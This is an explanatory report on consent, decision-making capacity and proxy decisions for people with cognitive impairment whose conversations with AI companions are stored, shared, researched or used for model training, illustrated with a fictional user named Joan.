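# Consent and data use for AI conversations with people who have cognitive impairment

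## Cognitive impairment, consent and the uses made of a conversation

Cognitive impairment is a reduction in a person's memory, understanding or judgement caused by dementia, intellectual disability, brain injury, delirium or a similar condition. People with cognitive impairment now talk to artificial intelligence (AI) over companion phones in care homes, with small robots in their living rooms, in research studies, and on the same general chatbots as everyone else. Companies and researchers can store what these people say, read it, pass it to relatives, study it and use it to improve a model. Consent is a common justification for these uses, but it requires abilities that cognitive impairment can weaken. It weakens them unevenly, so the same person may be able to agree to one use of her words but not to another.

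### Kinds of impairment

Dementia is a decline in memory, thinking and the ability to manage daily life that worsens over time. In 2021, 57 million people had it, and nearly 10 million more develop it each year, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Dementia* (2026). Alzheimer's disease may contribute to 60–70% of cases. Vascular dementia, dementia with Lewy bodies (abnormal deposits of protein in nerve cells) and frontotemporal dementia account for many of the others, and the forms often overlap. Early on, people forget recent events and lose track of conversations, and some find it hard to make decisions.

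An intellectual disability begins before adulthood and lasts for life. It limits learning, reasoning and everyday skills, but it is mostly stable. A person who cannot follow a page of legal text may follow the same content in short sentences with pictures. Brain injury, from a blow to the head or a stroke, usually happens suddenly, and people often recover part of what they lost over the following months. Its effects can be hard to spot in conversation because someone may talk fluently and still struggle to weigh consequences or control impulses. Delirium is confusion that develops within hours or days, often with an infection, an operation or a new medicine. It comes and goes through the day and usually clears once doctors treat the cause. People with dementia are especially prone to it.

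The best time to ask for consent depends on the course of the condition. A researcher who meets someone in delirium can often wait until it passes. With dementia, waiting is usually the worst policy, because the person is more likely to be able to decide this year than next.

None of these diagnoses settles whether a person can consent, because decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. WHO notes that dementia affects each person differently, depending on the underlying disease, other illnesses and how the person functioned before. A woman with moderate Alzheimer's disease may know that she does not want her son to hear about a fall, yet not understand that a company could adjust a model using recordings of her voice. The first decision draws on lifelong preferences about someone she knows, while the second requires her to hold several unfamiliar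 facts in mind at once. Treating her diagnosis as proof that she cannot consent would take away the decision about her son, which she could have made. Plenty of people with dementia have no diagnosis, so a clean medical record is also weak evidence of capacity. Clinicians and researchers test capacity separately for each decision.

### Where the conversations happen

Some products are designed for this group. Amical, a startup from Québec, makes a telephone with no screen or buttons. A person picks up the handset and starts talking to an AI voice, and the phone also takes ordinary family calls. More than 80 care facilities in Québec already use it, with further sites in Ontario, the United States, France and Luxembourg, according to Dementia Researcher's *Free AI Companion Phones for UK Dementia Research* (2026). A care home in south-west France is testing Livana, a conversational AI that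 families personalise for each resident, according to Blick's *En France, l'IA se met au service des malades d'Alzheimer* (2026).

Other companions reach older people at home. An AI caller named "Mary", from the company inTouch, phones at the same time each day for 10 to 15 minutes and works through a library of more than 1,400 questions about family and life history, according to TechIntelPro's *inTouch launches AI companion to combat senior loneliness in North America*. ElliQ, a talking robot that looks like a desk lamp, stands beside a touch screen and can start a conversation unprompted. Its maker, Intuition Robotics, designed it for isolated older people living alone, not for people with dementia, but some of its owners will develop dementia.

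Research systems are more varied, and most studies of them are small. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* (Chan, Ng and Liu, 2026) reviewed 40 studies. Robots featured in 24, text chatbots in 12, and a voice-only telephone service in only one. Eight of the 40 used large language models or other generative AI. Most of the non-randomised studies recruited fewer than thirty people. The text chatbots mainly served caregivers, so their data can include a lot about a person with dementia who never typed anything.

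Providers of general chatbots usually don't know that a given user is impaired. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) notes that people ask these chatbots about health, money, work and relationships. A user who is losing track of such things may have more reason than most to ask.

### What makes consent valid

Consent is valid only if a person knows what she is agreeing to, agrees freely, has the capacity to decide, and can withdraw her consent. Each of these conditions is hard to meet when she is agreeing to a conversation.

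Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025) states in capital letters that anyone who interacts with the robot agrees to the whole policy, including the collection of certain health information. In its code of ethics, the company promises to make sure that the user "truly understands what they are consenting to". *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces that code in full and treats it as a serious attempt at guidance. Two of the paper's seven authors work for Intuition Robotics, one of them as chief executive. But a person can chat with a robot for years without understanding any of its privacy policy, so consent by use cannot ensure the understanding that the code promises. The gap between agreeing and understanding is wider when the user is cognitively impaired.

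France-Guyane's *Compagnon artificiel, robot stimulateur... L'IA, au chevet des malades d'Alzheimer* (2026) describes Mrs R., an 83-year-old care-home resident, taking a call from an AI that speaks in the voice of her grandson Bastien. A resident who believes she is talking to her grandson does not know that a company is involved, so nobody could say she has agreed to what the company does.

Whether consent is freely given is harder to judge, because pressure on a cognitively impaired user is rarely obvious. A resident depends on the care assistant who hands her the phone, and a lonely man may agree to anything that keeps his AI companion talking. *Artificial intelligence in dementia care* (2026), a policy paper, adds that people with dementia may come to depend on others to interpret AI output and act on it, often in a private home where no outsider is watching.

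Memory loss interferes most with the right to withdraw consent. Intuition Robotics promises to delete a user's personal information if she withdraws consent and tells customer support, with exceptions for legal duties and disputes. A healthy user might do this in ten minutes, but it requires her to remember that the company exists, that it holds recordings of her and that she agreed to let it keep them.

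People who cannot give valid consent can still show what they want, for example by reaching for the phone with pleasure or by putting it down and turning away. Researchers call these signs assent and dissent. Both deserve weight, especially dissent, but they are not evidence that the person has understood what happens to their words.

### Joan's phone

Joan, a fictional user, is 78, lives alone and has mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease. Last spring her daughter Alison installed an AI phone companion in Joan's kitchen. Alison pays for it and accepted the provider's terms, which Joan never saw. Alison has no formal legal authority to decide for her mother. Joan talks to the companion every day and clearly enjoys it. In the mornings she can explain that it is a computer, but by evening she sometimes mistakes it for a neighbour.

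One morning Joan tells the companion that she fell on Sunday. She asks it not to tell Alison, who would put her in a home.

Joan's absence from the paperwork has real parallels. Luza is a prototype service that arranges AI calls to older adults. Its *Privacy Policy* (2026) is addressed to the adult child or carer who signed up, and uses "you" to mean that person. It refers to the person who receives the calls as "your mum" or "the senior".

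### Six uses of one call

To answer Joan, the provider has to process her words. Software turns her speech into text, a language model composes a reply and a synthetic voice speaks it. Joan benefits immediately, and the data need last no longer than the call. According to Axios, Apple comes close to this with its own AI features, handling what it can on the user's device and using data from harder requests only to fulfil them. If a provider discards the words afterwards, there is nothing to undo. Joan's consent is also easiest to believe in for this use, because she picks up the handset to talk, though even here it is doubtful on the evenings when she thinks she has rung a neighbour.

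Storing the call as memory benefits Joan too, perhaps more than it would a user with a good memory. In Université Laval's *Bâtir des ponts entre l'innovation et les soins pour mieux vieillir* (2026), André Côté, a professor who is helping to test the Amical phone, describes an anxious person who calls at two in the morning to ask why her son has not come. The companion can remind her that he did come, at what time, and what he told her. In systems of this kind, "learning" about a user generally means saving notes and supplying them to the model at the next call, without changing the model itself. These notes can last as long as the account, or longer. Intuition Robotics keeps personal information for at least six years after a user stops using its service, and by then Joan may well be unable to ask for its deletion. Many services let users look through stored memories and delete particular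 ones, sometimes just by asking the chatbot, but Joan would first have to recall what she had said.

A call about a fall may also reach a human reviewer. Some providers have employees or contractors read conversations to catch distress, abuse or dangerous answers, often after an automatic filter has flagged them. The review helps Joan if the reviewer realises that she is hurt, and it helps later users if the reviewer finds that the companion gave bad advice. It also gives the provider some protection against blame. The provider may keep copies in its safety records on a different schedule from the user's own history, and deleting them later does not change the fact that a stranger has read the conversation.

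Joan's interests differ most obviously from other people's when her data is shared with family or care staff. Companies also advertise this sharing. inTouch sends families insights into a relative's well-being after each call, and Amical gives care homes a portal where staff receive notifications and track residents' status. *A Dashboard for Managing an Ecosystem and People With Dementia* (Amabili, Maranesi and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extensive system, on trial in Italy, Taiwan and the Netherlands, that connects a small talking robot to motion sensors, a location tracker and a smart mattress. Software combines the readings and shows caregivers a rating for each person, from "great" to "abnormal".

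Families and staff gain relief and time, and the person benefits whenever somebody spots a real problem early. But people may tell a machine things they would not tell those around them. Tober (2026), in *The friend she needs to call*, reports that participants in Ottawa care homes told an AI companion things they no longer felt comfortable telling busy staff. Joan's fall is that kind of secret, and it is dangerous to keep. Berlinger and colleagues recount that, while developing ElliQ, the Intuition Robotics team debated whether a caregiver who had paid for the robot should have a claim on the data, and decided in favour of the user's control. Under that rule, Alison would learn nothing without Joan's permission. The rule is good, but it is hard to apply to someone who may give permission on Tuesday and have forgotten it by Wednesday. Summaries last as long as the portal keeps them or a relative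 keeps the message. Joan could stop future summaries, but Alison would still know about any fall she had already read about.

Research analysis shifts the benefit further from the speaker, towards scientists, the company and people who will develop dementia later. The research is needed, as a systematic review cited by Dementia Researcher found only nine studies of language-model companions involving older adults, with a median of 12 participants. Amical is lending phones to British research teams free of charge and offers them de-identified data (records without the details that readily identify a person) from their own participants. Intuition Robotics reserves the right to share anonymised information more widely, with research groups, universities and advertisers. Research data are commonly kept for years, and findings remain public after publication. A team can remove Joan's calls while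 it holds the key that links her name to them, but it may be unable to tell which calls are hers once it destroys the key.

Model training uses people's conversations to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The developer gains most directly. Future users may also gain, including those with cognitive impairment. Chan and colleagues found that failed speech recognition was the technical barrier studies reported most consistently, and a developer would need recordings of people like Joan to fix it. Joan might benefit slightly if she is still using the companion when it improves.

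Training is also the use that a family will find hardest to identify in the documents. Stanford HAI's *Be careful what you tell your AI chatbot* reports that six leading American developers feed users' inputs back into their models, and that some of them offer no way to opt out. Amical states that it never uses data "to train public AI models", which leaves open whether it trains private ones. Intuition Robotics lists developing and improving its services among its purposes, which could include training. Alison could read all of this carefully and still not know whether the call about the fall would be used for training.

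The effects of training last as long as the model does, and can pass to later models built from it. If Joan or Alison later asked for deletion, the provider could erase the recording and transcript, but the model's parameters would not change, and models can sometimes reproduce passages of their training text. The dependable remedy is to retrain the model without those calls, which a provider is unlikely to do for one person.

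## Checking whether a person can consent to each use

Most methods of checking whether Joan can consent to each of these uses are based on a model by the psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum, who divided decision-making capacity into four abilities.

Understanding means grasping the relevant facts. Joan understands family sharing if she can explain in her own words that Alison would receive a summary of her calls. Appreciation means seeing that the facts apply to oneself. Joan might describe the summaries accurately and still believe that her own calls stay private. Reasoning means comparing the options and their consequences, such as weighing Alison's help after a fall against the risk of losing her home. Expressing a choice means making a decision and communicating it, in speech or otherwise.

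Gilbert, Bosquet and colleagues (2017) write in *Assessing capacity to consent for research in cognitively impaired older patients* that poor memory affects all four abilities, especially understanding and reasoning. Apathy or trouble with language can also make it harder to express a choice.

### The legal test in England and Wales

Under section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity if she cannot make a particular decision when she needs to because of a temporary or permanent impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Nobody may infer a lack of capacity merely from her age, her appearance or a condition that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. The law presumes capacity, and anyone who disputes it in court must show that the person more likely than not lacks it.

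Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person is unable to decide if she cannot do one or more of the following: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* call this a "functional" test because it focuses on the process of deciding. The list doesn't include appreciation, which means believing that the facts apply to oneself, but someone who lacks it can hardly weigh those facts.

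Two provisions matter a great deal for people with dementia. Retaining information for a short period can be enough, so Joan need not remember the conversation next week. She also counts as able to understand if she can follow an explanation suited to her, such as one in simple language or with visual aids. Failing a test on an unedited privacy policy is therefore very weak evidence that she cannot consent.

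The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of saying yes, saying no, or not deciding. For model training, it would have to include the fact that deleting a recording does not change a model already trained on it.

### The MacArthur interview

The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR) is the most widely used instrument for assessing whether someone can consent to research. An interviewer explains a study, asks the person about it and probes unclear answers. There are 21 items: 13 on understanding, three on appreciation, four on reasoning and one on expressing a choice. Each answer scores 0 if inadequate, 1 if partial and 2 if adequate, so the maximum scores for the four areas are 26, 6, 8 and 2. Interviewers need training and must adapt the content to each study. Most interviews take 15 to 25 minutes.

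The tool has no official pass mark. A human assessor judges whether the person can consent, using the scores as evidence and also considering how risky the decision is.

Kim and colleagues (2001), in *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent*, tried to find which interview scores would match expert opinion on whether a person can consent. They interviewed 37 people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease and 15 healthy older people about a hypothetical low-risk drug trial. Without knowing the scores, three psychiatrists listened to recorded interviews with 18 of the patients and judged 10 of them capable of consenting.

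The best pass mark for understanding was 18 out of 26, which wrongly failed one of the ten capable people and passed one of the eight whom the psychiatrists thought incapable. A pass mark of 5 out of 6 for appreciation failed two capable people and passed no incapable ones. For reasoning, a pass mark of 6 out of 8 failed no capable people and passed two incapable ones. These results are decent, but the sample is so small that one person changes an error rate by at least ten percentage points.

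The researchers then applied the marks to all 37 patients, and 23 fell short on at least one ability. When the researchers based the marks on the healthy group's scores instead, 31 fell short. Whether eight people counted as capable therefore depended on how the marks were set. Kim and colleagues warn that their marks may suit only studies of similar risk and complexity, and a decision about model training is not similar in those ways.

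Experts disagree about who can consent, so their judgment is an unreliable standard. All three psychiatrists agreed on only 12 of the 16 people they all rated. Kim's team later interviewed 188 people with Alzheimer's disease, and five psychiatrists independently judged each interview. The Hospitalist reports that 82 of the 188 were judged capable of consenting to a lower-risk trial. Agreement between pairs of psychiatrists ranged from 0.17 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some psychiatrists were stricter than others. If a provider relies on one assessor in a borderline case, the verdict depends partly on which assessor it uses.

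### The ten-question screen

Few companies will give every customer a 20-minute interview. The University of California, San Diego Brief Assessment of Capacity to Consent (UBACC) is shorter, with ten questions that usually take less than five minutes. Each answer is scored from 0 to 2, as in the longer interview, for a maximum of 20. The usual pass mark is 14.5.

*A new brief instrument for assessing decisional capacity for clinical research* (Jeste and colleagues, 2007) describes a tool for identifying people who need a fuller assessment or more explanation. Jeste and colleagues tested it on 127 outpatients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 30 healthy people. According to Gilbert and colleagues, its sensitivity was 89% and its specificity 100%, so it made few errors. But those rates may not carry over to people with dementia.

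In *Application of a Decisional Capacity Assessment for Older Research Participants*, Xu, Fields and colleagues (2023) put the questions by telephone to 130 cognitively impaired clients of a meal-delivery charity in Texas, aged 65 to 93. The study was a telephone-based social programme, so the setting was similar to Joan's.

| What the question asks, in short | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| What is the study for? | 89.2% |
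| Why do you want to take part? | 90.8% |
| Is it mainly research or mainly treatment? | 77.7% |
| Must you take part if you'd rather not? | 96.2% |
| Will you keep your usual services if you withdraw? | 94.6% |
| What will you have to do? | 72.3% |
| What are the risks or discomforts? | 53.1% |
| What are the possible benefits? | 90.8% |
| Could you get no benefit at all? | 12.3% |
| Will you be paid? (replaces a question about who pays for treating injuries) | 98.5% |

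Nearly everyone knew that the study was voluntary, but nearly nine in ten did not understand that it might not help them. Some insisted that it would, even after the researchers explained again. This may be partly because they had first heard about the study from case managers they trusted. People who talk to a friendly AI companion every day could easily make the same mistake about a request from its maker.

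The total score can hide this kind of error. Someone who scores zero on the questions about risks and lack of benefit but answers the other eight perfectly gets 16 and passes. Xu and colleagues also found that answers to the ten questions were only weakly related. The scale's internal consistency was 0.30, compared with 0.77 in the original patients, so it is doubtful that the total measures any single thing.

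Seaman, Terhorst and colleagues found a different weakness in 2015, when they tested the UBACC on 132 people, 52 of whom had mild to moderate cognitive impairment. Scores rose with general cognitive ability, as they should, but the questions measured almost nothing except understanding. A person who knows the facts but doesn't believe they apply to her could therefore pass.

Even the pass mark varies. Researchers on *SUCCEED Africa*, a pilot study of support for people with psychosis, treat a score of 11 or below as a sign of incapacity. At 12 or above, they still have to use their judgement and seek a second opinion if they need one, which seems the right way to use a screen. Jeste and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand which questions are essential to a study and which answers deserve full marks. A sensible provider would also require an adequate answer to every essential question,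 whatever the total score.

### Help before the test

If an assessor skips the explanation, the questions measure what the person already knew. The first supports to try are easy to provide: plain words, short sections with a pause after each, a quiet room, and a time of day when the person is at her best, which for Joan is the morning.

After each section, the assessor can ask the person to say it back in their own words. If they get something wrong, the assessor can correct it and ask again. In *Feasibility, experiences and outcomes of using DIALOG+ in primary care*, the Ugandan researchers allow up to three attempts at the UBACC and use the answers to guide the next explanation.

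There is less evidence than one might expect that pictures and videos help people understand a decision. *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients* (Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 30 people with early Alzheimer's disease about a hypothetical treatment. Fourteen of them also saw a brain scan, a graph of the drug's effect and the medicine box. They averaged 4.85 out of 6 for understanding, compared with 5.27 for those who had only the spoken explanation. The difference was not statistically significant, and the study was too small to rule out a benefit. However, brain scans are hard to interpret, and the researchers suspect that their aids were distracting or overwhelming.

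Other trials they review suggest that conversation helps. In one, a slideshow and an improved consent form worked equally well, and spoken re-explanation was associated with better understanding. In another, multimedia made no significant difference. A memory and organisational aid improved capacity to consent in a randomised trial. So a short video about model training is worth trying with Joan, as long as someone then checks what she understood.

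Consent forms can themselves be difficult for people with dementia. For *Developing a dementia friendly approach to consent in dementia research*, Pyer and Ward (2023) held focus groups in England with 12 people with dementia, six relatives and five service staff. They began the work after a dementia service reported that its members had found the consent process more demanding than the research. One man with dementia said of forms that "if it gets too wordy I don't read it". He wanted someone to ask him the questions aloud and fill in the answers. A relative said his mother becomes anxious after signing things because she remembers the paperwork but not what it was for.

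*Informed consent in dementia research* (Diaz, Birck and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-day meeting of 29 people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment and their supporters, where length was also a complaint. The participants found one form too medical and "legalistic". They suggested a warmer tone, a box of key points after each section and traffic-light colours for levels of risk. One wanted time to talk to his children, and said that without it "sometimes you sign out of desperation".

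The same group wanted to know whether profit-making companies would receive their information, and they thought that many people would not understand words such as "pseudonymisation". They also noticed that people may feel guilty about refusing if they are told how much they could help others. An honest explanation to Joan of how her companion data will be used should mention early on that a company will profit, and should not dwell on how much she could help future patients.

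### Five questions about model training

If Joan's provider asks her about training as a separate decision, it first has to choose which facts to test her on. The manuals for the MacArthur tools recommend the two or three most important facts about each of the features, benefits and risks, according to *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR* (Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh, 2025). When the three researchers asked specialists to choose these facts for two Alzheimer's drugs, the specialists' first answers varied widely, and they agreed only after seeing one another's choices.

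An assessor visits Joan at ten in the morning. Alison stays out of the room, since Joan is keeping something from her. The assessor reads this aloud, stopping after each sentence:

"The phone company wants to use recordings of your calls to improve its computer. Lots of other people talk to that computer. The company hopes to make money from it. Your private calls would be included, and there is a small chance that the computer would repeat some of your words to other people. You can say no, and your phone will work just the same. If you say yes and then change your mind, the company can delete the recordings, but it can't remove what the computer has already learned from them."

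The assessor asks open questions, because a person can nod in reply to a closed question without understanding it. The assessor writes down beforehand how to score each answer, as researchers in Botswana do with the UBACC in *A culturally adapted brief intervention for post-traumatic stress disorder*.

| Question | Ability | Worth 2 | Worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would the company do with your recordings? | Understanding | Use them to improve a computer that other people talk to | "Remember me for next time" |
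| If you said yes and changed your mind next year, what could the company undo? | Understanding | It could delete the recordings but not take them out of the computer | "They'd take it all out" |
| Which of your own calls would it use? | Appreciation | Any of them, private ones too | "Oh, not mine, I only chat" |
| What would happen to your phone if you said no? | Understanding | Nothing | "They'd come and fetch it" |
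| What would you like to do, and why that and not the other? | Reasoning and choice | Either choice, with a reason that compares the two | "Whatever you think, dear" |

A partly right answer earns 1. The third question has the advantage that the assessor can ask it without knowing about the fall.

The assessor first checks whether Joan can consent to daily use. Joan explains that the phone is a computer run by a company, that it hears what she says and answers her, and that she can hang up whenever she likes. She enjoys talking to it and would miss it. This is enough for her to make an informed decision to keep using it, at least in the mornings.

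She also does well on most of the training questions. She knows that the company would use her calls, including private ones, to improve the computer for other people, and that she can keep her phone whether or not she agrees. She doesn't much like the idea of strangers hearing her, but would say yes because it might help somebody. When the assessor asks what the company could undo, she says she would ring and they would take it all out. The assessor explains again, then a third time in different words. Joan nods each time and gives the same answer.

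She has scored 8 out of 10, proportionally well above the UBACC's pass mark. But she has missed the fact that distinguishes training from most of the other uses, and she may be willing only because of that mistake. On the balance of probabilities, she cannot consent to training that morning, but her decision to use the phone remains valid.

The test is whether Joan can understand the point once somebody has explained it properly. Plenty of healthy adults would get the second question wrong without an explanation, because most chatbot users have never thought about what deletion does to a trained model. It may therefore seem unfair to hold Joan to a standard that nobody applies to them, but most of them could understand the point if it were explained. The provider can check this by trying the explanation and the questions on a few unimpaired people of Joan's age. In Kim and colleagues' study,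 ten of the 15 healthy participants got full marks for understanding, which suggests that the explanation was clear enough. If the people the provider tries this on fail too, it should rewrite the explanation before it draws any conclusion about Joan.

No study has validated these five questions, and six interviews of this kind would tire Joan out. A stepped approach is more realistic. *The U-ARE protocol* describes the one used at an Alzheimer's research centre in Wisconsin, which builds a brief interview into the consent process to save time while protecting participants. A companion provider could check consent to daily use in a two-minute chat and keep the longer interview for training and research, where the effects of a mistake last longest.

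### How checks fail

Probably the most common mistake is to treat polite agreement as consent. In *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, 76 people with the disease took the medical treatment version of the MacArthur interview. They averaged 1.8 out of 2 for expressing a choice but only 0.7 out of 2 for understanding benefits and risks. Most of them could therefore give a clear answer to a question they had only partly understood. Kim and colleagues likewise warn that some people keep their "social graces" after losing the capacity to consent. A warm "yes, of course" from Joan should count only as assent.

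Judging a person's overall capacity from a diagnosis leads to both underestimates and overestimates. Karneboge and colleagues report that doctors and relatives tend to underestimate capacity in people with Alzheimer's disease and overestimate it in people with mild cognitive impairment, a decline that falls short of dementia. Up to 20% of people with mild cognitive impairment may lack the capacity to make a treatment decision. Standard assessment tools would help, but in one survey only 4% of psychiatrists used the MacArthur treatment interview. Neither a diagnosis nor software that guesses at impairment from someone's speech can show what the person understands about a particular use of their data.

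A provider that keeps using Joan's data will need to check her capacity to consent again, because her result comes from one morning with one assessor. Huthwaite, Martin and colleagues (2006), in *Declining medical decision‐making capacity in mild AD*, followed 20 people with mild Alzheimer's disease for two years and, as the title indicates, found a decline. Scores can also change much sooner, for reasons other than decline. When Kim and colleagues had a second interviewer see eight of their patients within two weeks, the two sets of scores agreed less well than when two people marked the same interview.

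A ticked checkbox is the weakest evidence and the easiest to collect. It proves only that somebody ticked it, and in Joan's case that was Alison. Even when the user ticks the box herself, it doesn't record what she thought she was agreeing to. The Alzheimer's Society's *Consent and capacity of people with dementia* advises researchers to go by what they observe as well as what the person says. A useful record would therefore include the explanation Joan heard, her answers in her own words, the time of day, who else was in the room, and whether she seemed at ease or kept glancing at the door.

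## When someone else decides: proxy consent

Joan could not consent to model training on the morning of her assessment. The provider might turn to Alison. A proxy is anyone who decides or advises on behalf of a person who lacks capacity. Being Joan's daughter does not by itself make Alison a proxy, and no proxy has a say over decisions Joan can still make herself, such as whether to use the phone in the mornings.

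### Who can act

A court can appoint a guardian, called a deputy in England and Wales, and its order sets out what the guardian may decide. A person who still has capacity can choose her own proxy by signing a power of attorney. If she has chosen nobody, doctors in most American states turn to her relatives in an order fixed by the state, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007). England and Wales have no such order, and being next of kin gives a relative no legal power there. Doctors and social workers can also make decisions about someone's treatment or care.

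Lawmakers designed these powers for money, medicine and living arrangements, so they fit recorded conversations badly. An attorney for Joan's finances could pay the phone bill, but deciding who hears about her fall is not a financial matter. A health and welfare attorney has more relevant powers, but in England and Wales may act only on decisions that Joan cannot make, and must act in her best interests. Training a company's model hardly serves those interests. The law there also protects carers without formal authority when they do something reasonable as part of a person's care. That might cover Alison helping her mother use the phone when she is confused one evening, but it probably doesn't cover giving the recordings to a developer.

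A provider should ask which document or law gives the proxy authority, and whether that authority covers the intended use of the data. A proxy who has authority in one setting may not have it in another, because research ethics, data protection law and health privacy law each have their own rules about who may act for someone else.

Some American states have faced a similar question about cameras and microphones in care-home rooms. Minnesota Statutes' *Electronic Monitoring in Certain Facilities* gives first priority as proxy to a court-appointed guardian, then to a health care agent, then to someone the resident has designated in writing. Alison is none of these. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0494*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, would also accept an adult child, but only if her brothers and sisters agree in writing. In both states, relatives can act only after a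 clinician finds that the resident cannot understand the monitoring. Neither law would apply to Joan, who lives at home, and the legislators were not thinking of AI companions.

Berridge (2024), in *Technologies for Caregiving and Aging in Place*, reports an informal survey of 42 adult-protection investigators in Washington State. Thirty-one said they did not know what to recommend when someone lacks the capacity to consent to a monitoring device.

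### Two standards for the decision

A proxy can use substituted judgement, which means trying to make the choice the person would have made if she had capacity, or best interests, which means choosing what would be best for her. The two overlap in England and Wales, where the law uses best interests but requires the decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values.

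If Alison did have authority to decide about training, substituted judgement would require her to work out what Joan would say if she understood that training is irreversible. Joan gave blood for thirty years, but she also kept her number out of the phone book and never liked strangers knowing her business. Alison's answer would depend on whether she thinks Joan's generosity or her wish for privacy is the better guide. Joan's "yes" at the assessment is some evidence of generosity, but she gave it believing that the company could undo everything.

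The best interests test gives a clearer answer, which is to refuse. Joan would gain very little from training, would run a small risk that she could never reverse, and would lose nothing if Alison refused. English law leaves room to argue that helping others is one of Joan's values and so part of her interests, but Alison would need evidence that Joan wanted to help in this particular way, beyond knowing that her mother is kind.

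If Joan could not decide about family sharing either, the standards might conflict. Alison could make a good case that a 78-year-old who lives alone is safer if her daughter receives summaries of her calls. But substituted judgement requires Alison to know what Joan would want, and she does not know that Joan asked the phone to keep the fall from her. She would probably say that Mum tells her everything, and nobody could correct her without revealing the secret.

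Proxies do not always follow the standard they are supposed to. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Five rejected software that would predict the patient's wishes, because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own.

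### How accurate proxies are

The best-known figure for how accurately proxies predict patients' wishes comes from a 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, which covered 16 studies and 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies. Patients said what treatment they would want in imaginary situations, and their proxies separately predicted the answers. The proxies were right about 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing at a yes-or-no question. Proxies whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than those the law would have assigned.

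In their 2007 paper, Shalowitz and colleagues compared proxies with a crude rule. The rule assumed that everyone wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that nobody wants it if the chance is lower. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the proxies in 78.4%. These scenarios were relatively easy, and the proxies did better on them than on the full set. The rule used no information about the individual patient, so much of the proxies' success may have come from knowing what most people want.

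*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies involving cognitive impairment, found a similar median agreement of 71%, with results ranging from 33% to 100%.

Proxies seem to be less accurate about research. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, interviewed 200 pairs of patients and proxies in a Michigan emergency department about four imaginary strokes. None of the patients was having a stroke or confused. The last column, calculated from the study's counts, covers only cases in which the proxy would have accepted the option.

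| What the proxy had to decide | Pairs that agreed | Proxy's certainty, out of 10 | Proxy said yes but patient would have refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug, or no treatment | 96% | 8.4 | 4 of 195 |
| A procedure to remove the clot, in place of the drug | 87% | 8.0 | 9 of 11 |
| A standard trial of a new treatment | 74% | 7.8 | 18 of 27 |
| A trial that gradually moves patients to the better treatment | 49% | 7.5 | 43 of 100 |

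Agreement was high when nearly all patients wanted the same thing. When patients were divided, as they were over the last trial, proxies did about as well as chance and felt only slightly less certain. The last column matters most for data use, where the worst mistake is to consent for someone who would have refused. In an earlier intensive-care study that Bryant and colleagues cite, proxies made that mistake in 16% of cases for a low-risk study and 20.3% for a high-risk one.

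It is unclear whether talking beforehand helps. The 2006 review found that it didn't, and *I Wish I Knew* notes that such conversations may only make proxies less likely to admit that they don't know. But one study in the dementia review linked earlier discussion to a 29% increase in accuracy. Berridge also describes a trial of Let's Talk Tech, an online planning tool that takes a person with dementia and a care partner through technologies including AI companions. After 29 pairs used it, the care partners' knowledge of the other person's preferences improved by 30.5%, though the trial had no comparison group. Still, talking about the actual decision is probably more useful than talking about values in general, and Joan could do that now.

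### From treatment to data

No study appears to have tested whether relatives can predict what someone would let a company do with recordings of her conversations. The treatment studies are a poor substitute, since more than 90% of the scenarios in the 2006 review involved saving or prolonging a life. Very few people have told their children what they think about model training, though most have some view about being kept alive in a coma.

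The reasons for allowing proxy consent are also weaker here than in medicine. An unconscious patient needs somebody to decide about surgery, and delay could kill her. Training can go ahead without Joan's calls, and leaving them out does her no harm. A doctor who asks a relative to consent to treatment is also normally trying to help the patient, while a company that asks Alison to consent to training wants something for itself.

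People thinking about AI in general may not notice this difference. *Barriers and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales* (Pruski, Rollings and Withers, 2026) reports on focus groups with 21 health professionals, students, retirees and other members of the public. Participants broadly agreed that the ordinary standards of consent should apply to healthcare AI, including for patients who lack capacity. This is sensible when a clinician uses AI to help treat a patient, but the groups were not discussing whether a daughter could give a developer her mother's private calls.

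Alison also has a stake that relatives rarely have in a treatment decision, because the recordings are partly about her. For *The Speculative Future of Conversational AI for Neurocognitive Disorder Screening*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2026) interviewed a woman who had looked after her grandmother. She thought the AI should not collect information about caregivers. Alison might refuse to let the recordings be used for training in order to protect herself, and it would be hard to tell that refusal from one made for Joan's sake.

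### What carers underestimate

Home monitoring is a closer comparison. For *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology*, Berridge and Wetle (2019) interviewed ten American mothers and their adult children separately about location tracking, activity sensors and cameras. All ten children thought their mothers would not understand the technologies, but every mother could explain what data each technology collected, who would receive it and how. Seven of the children did not think it was important for their mother to fully understand.

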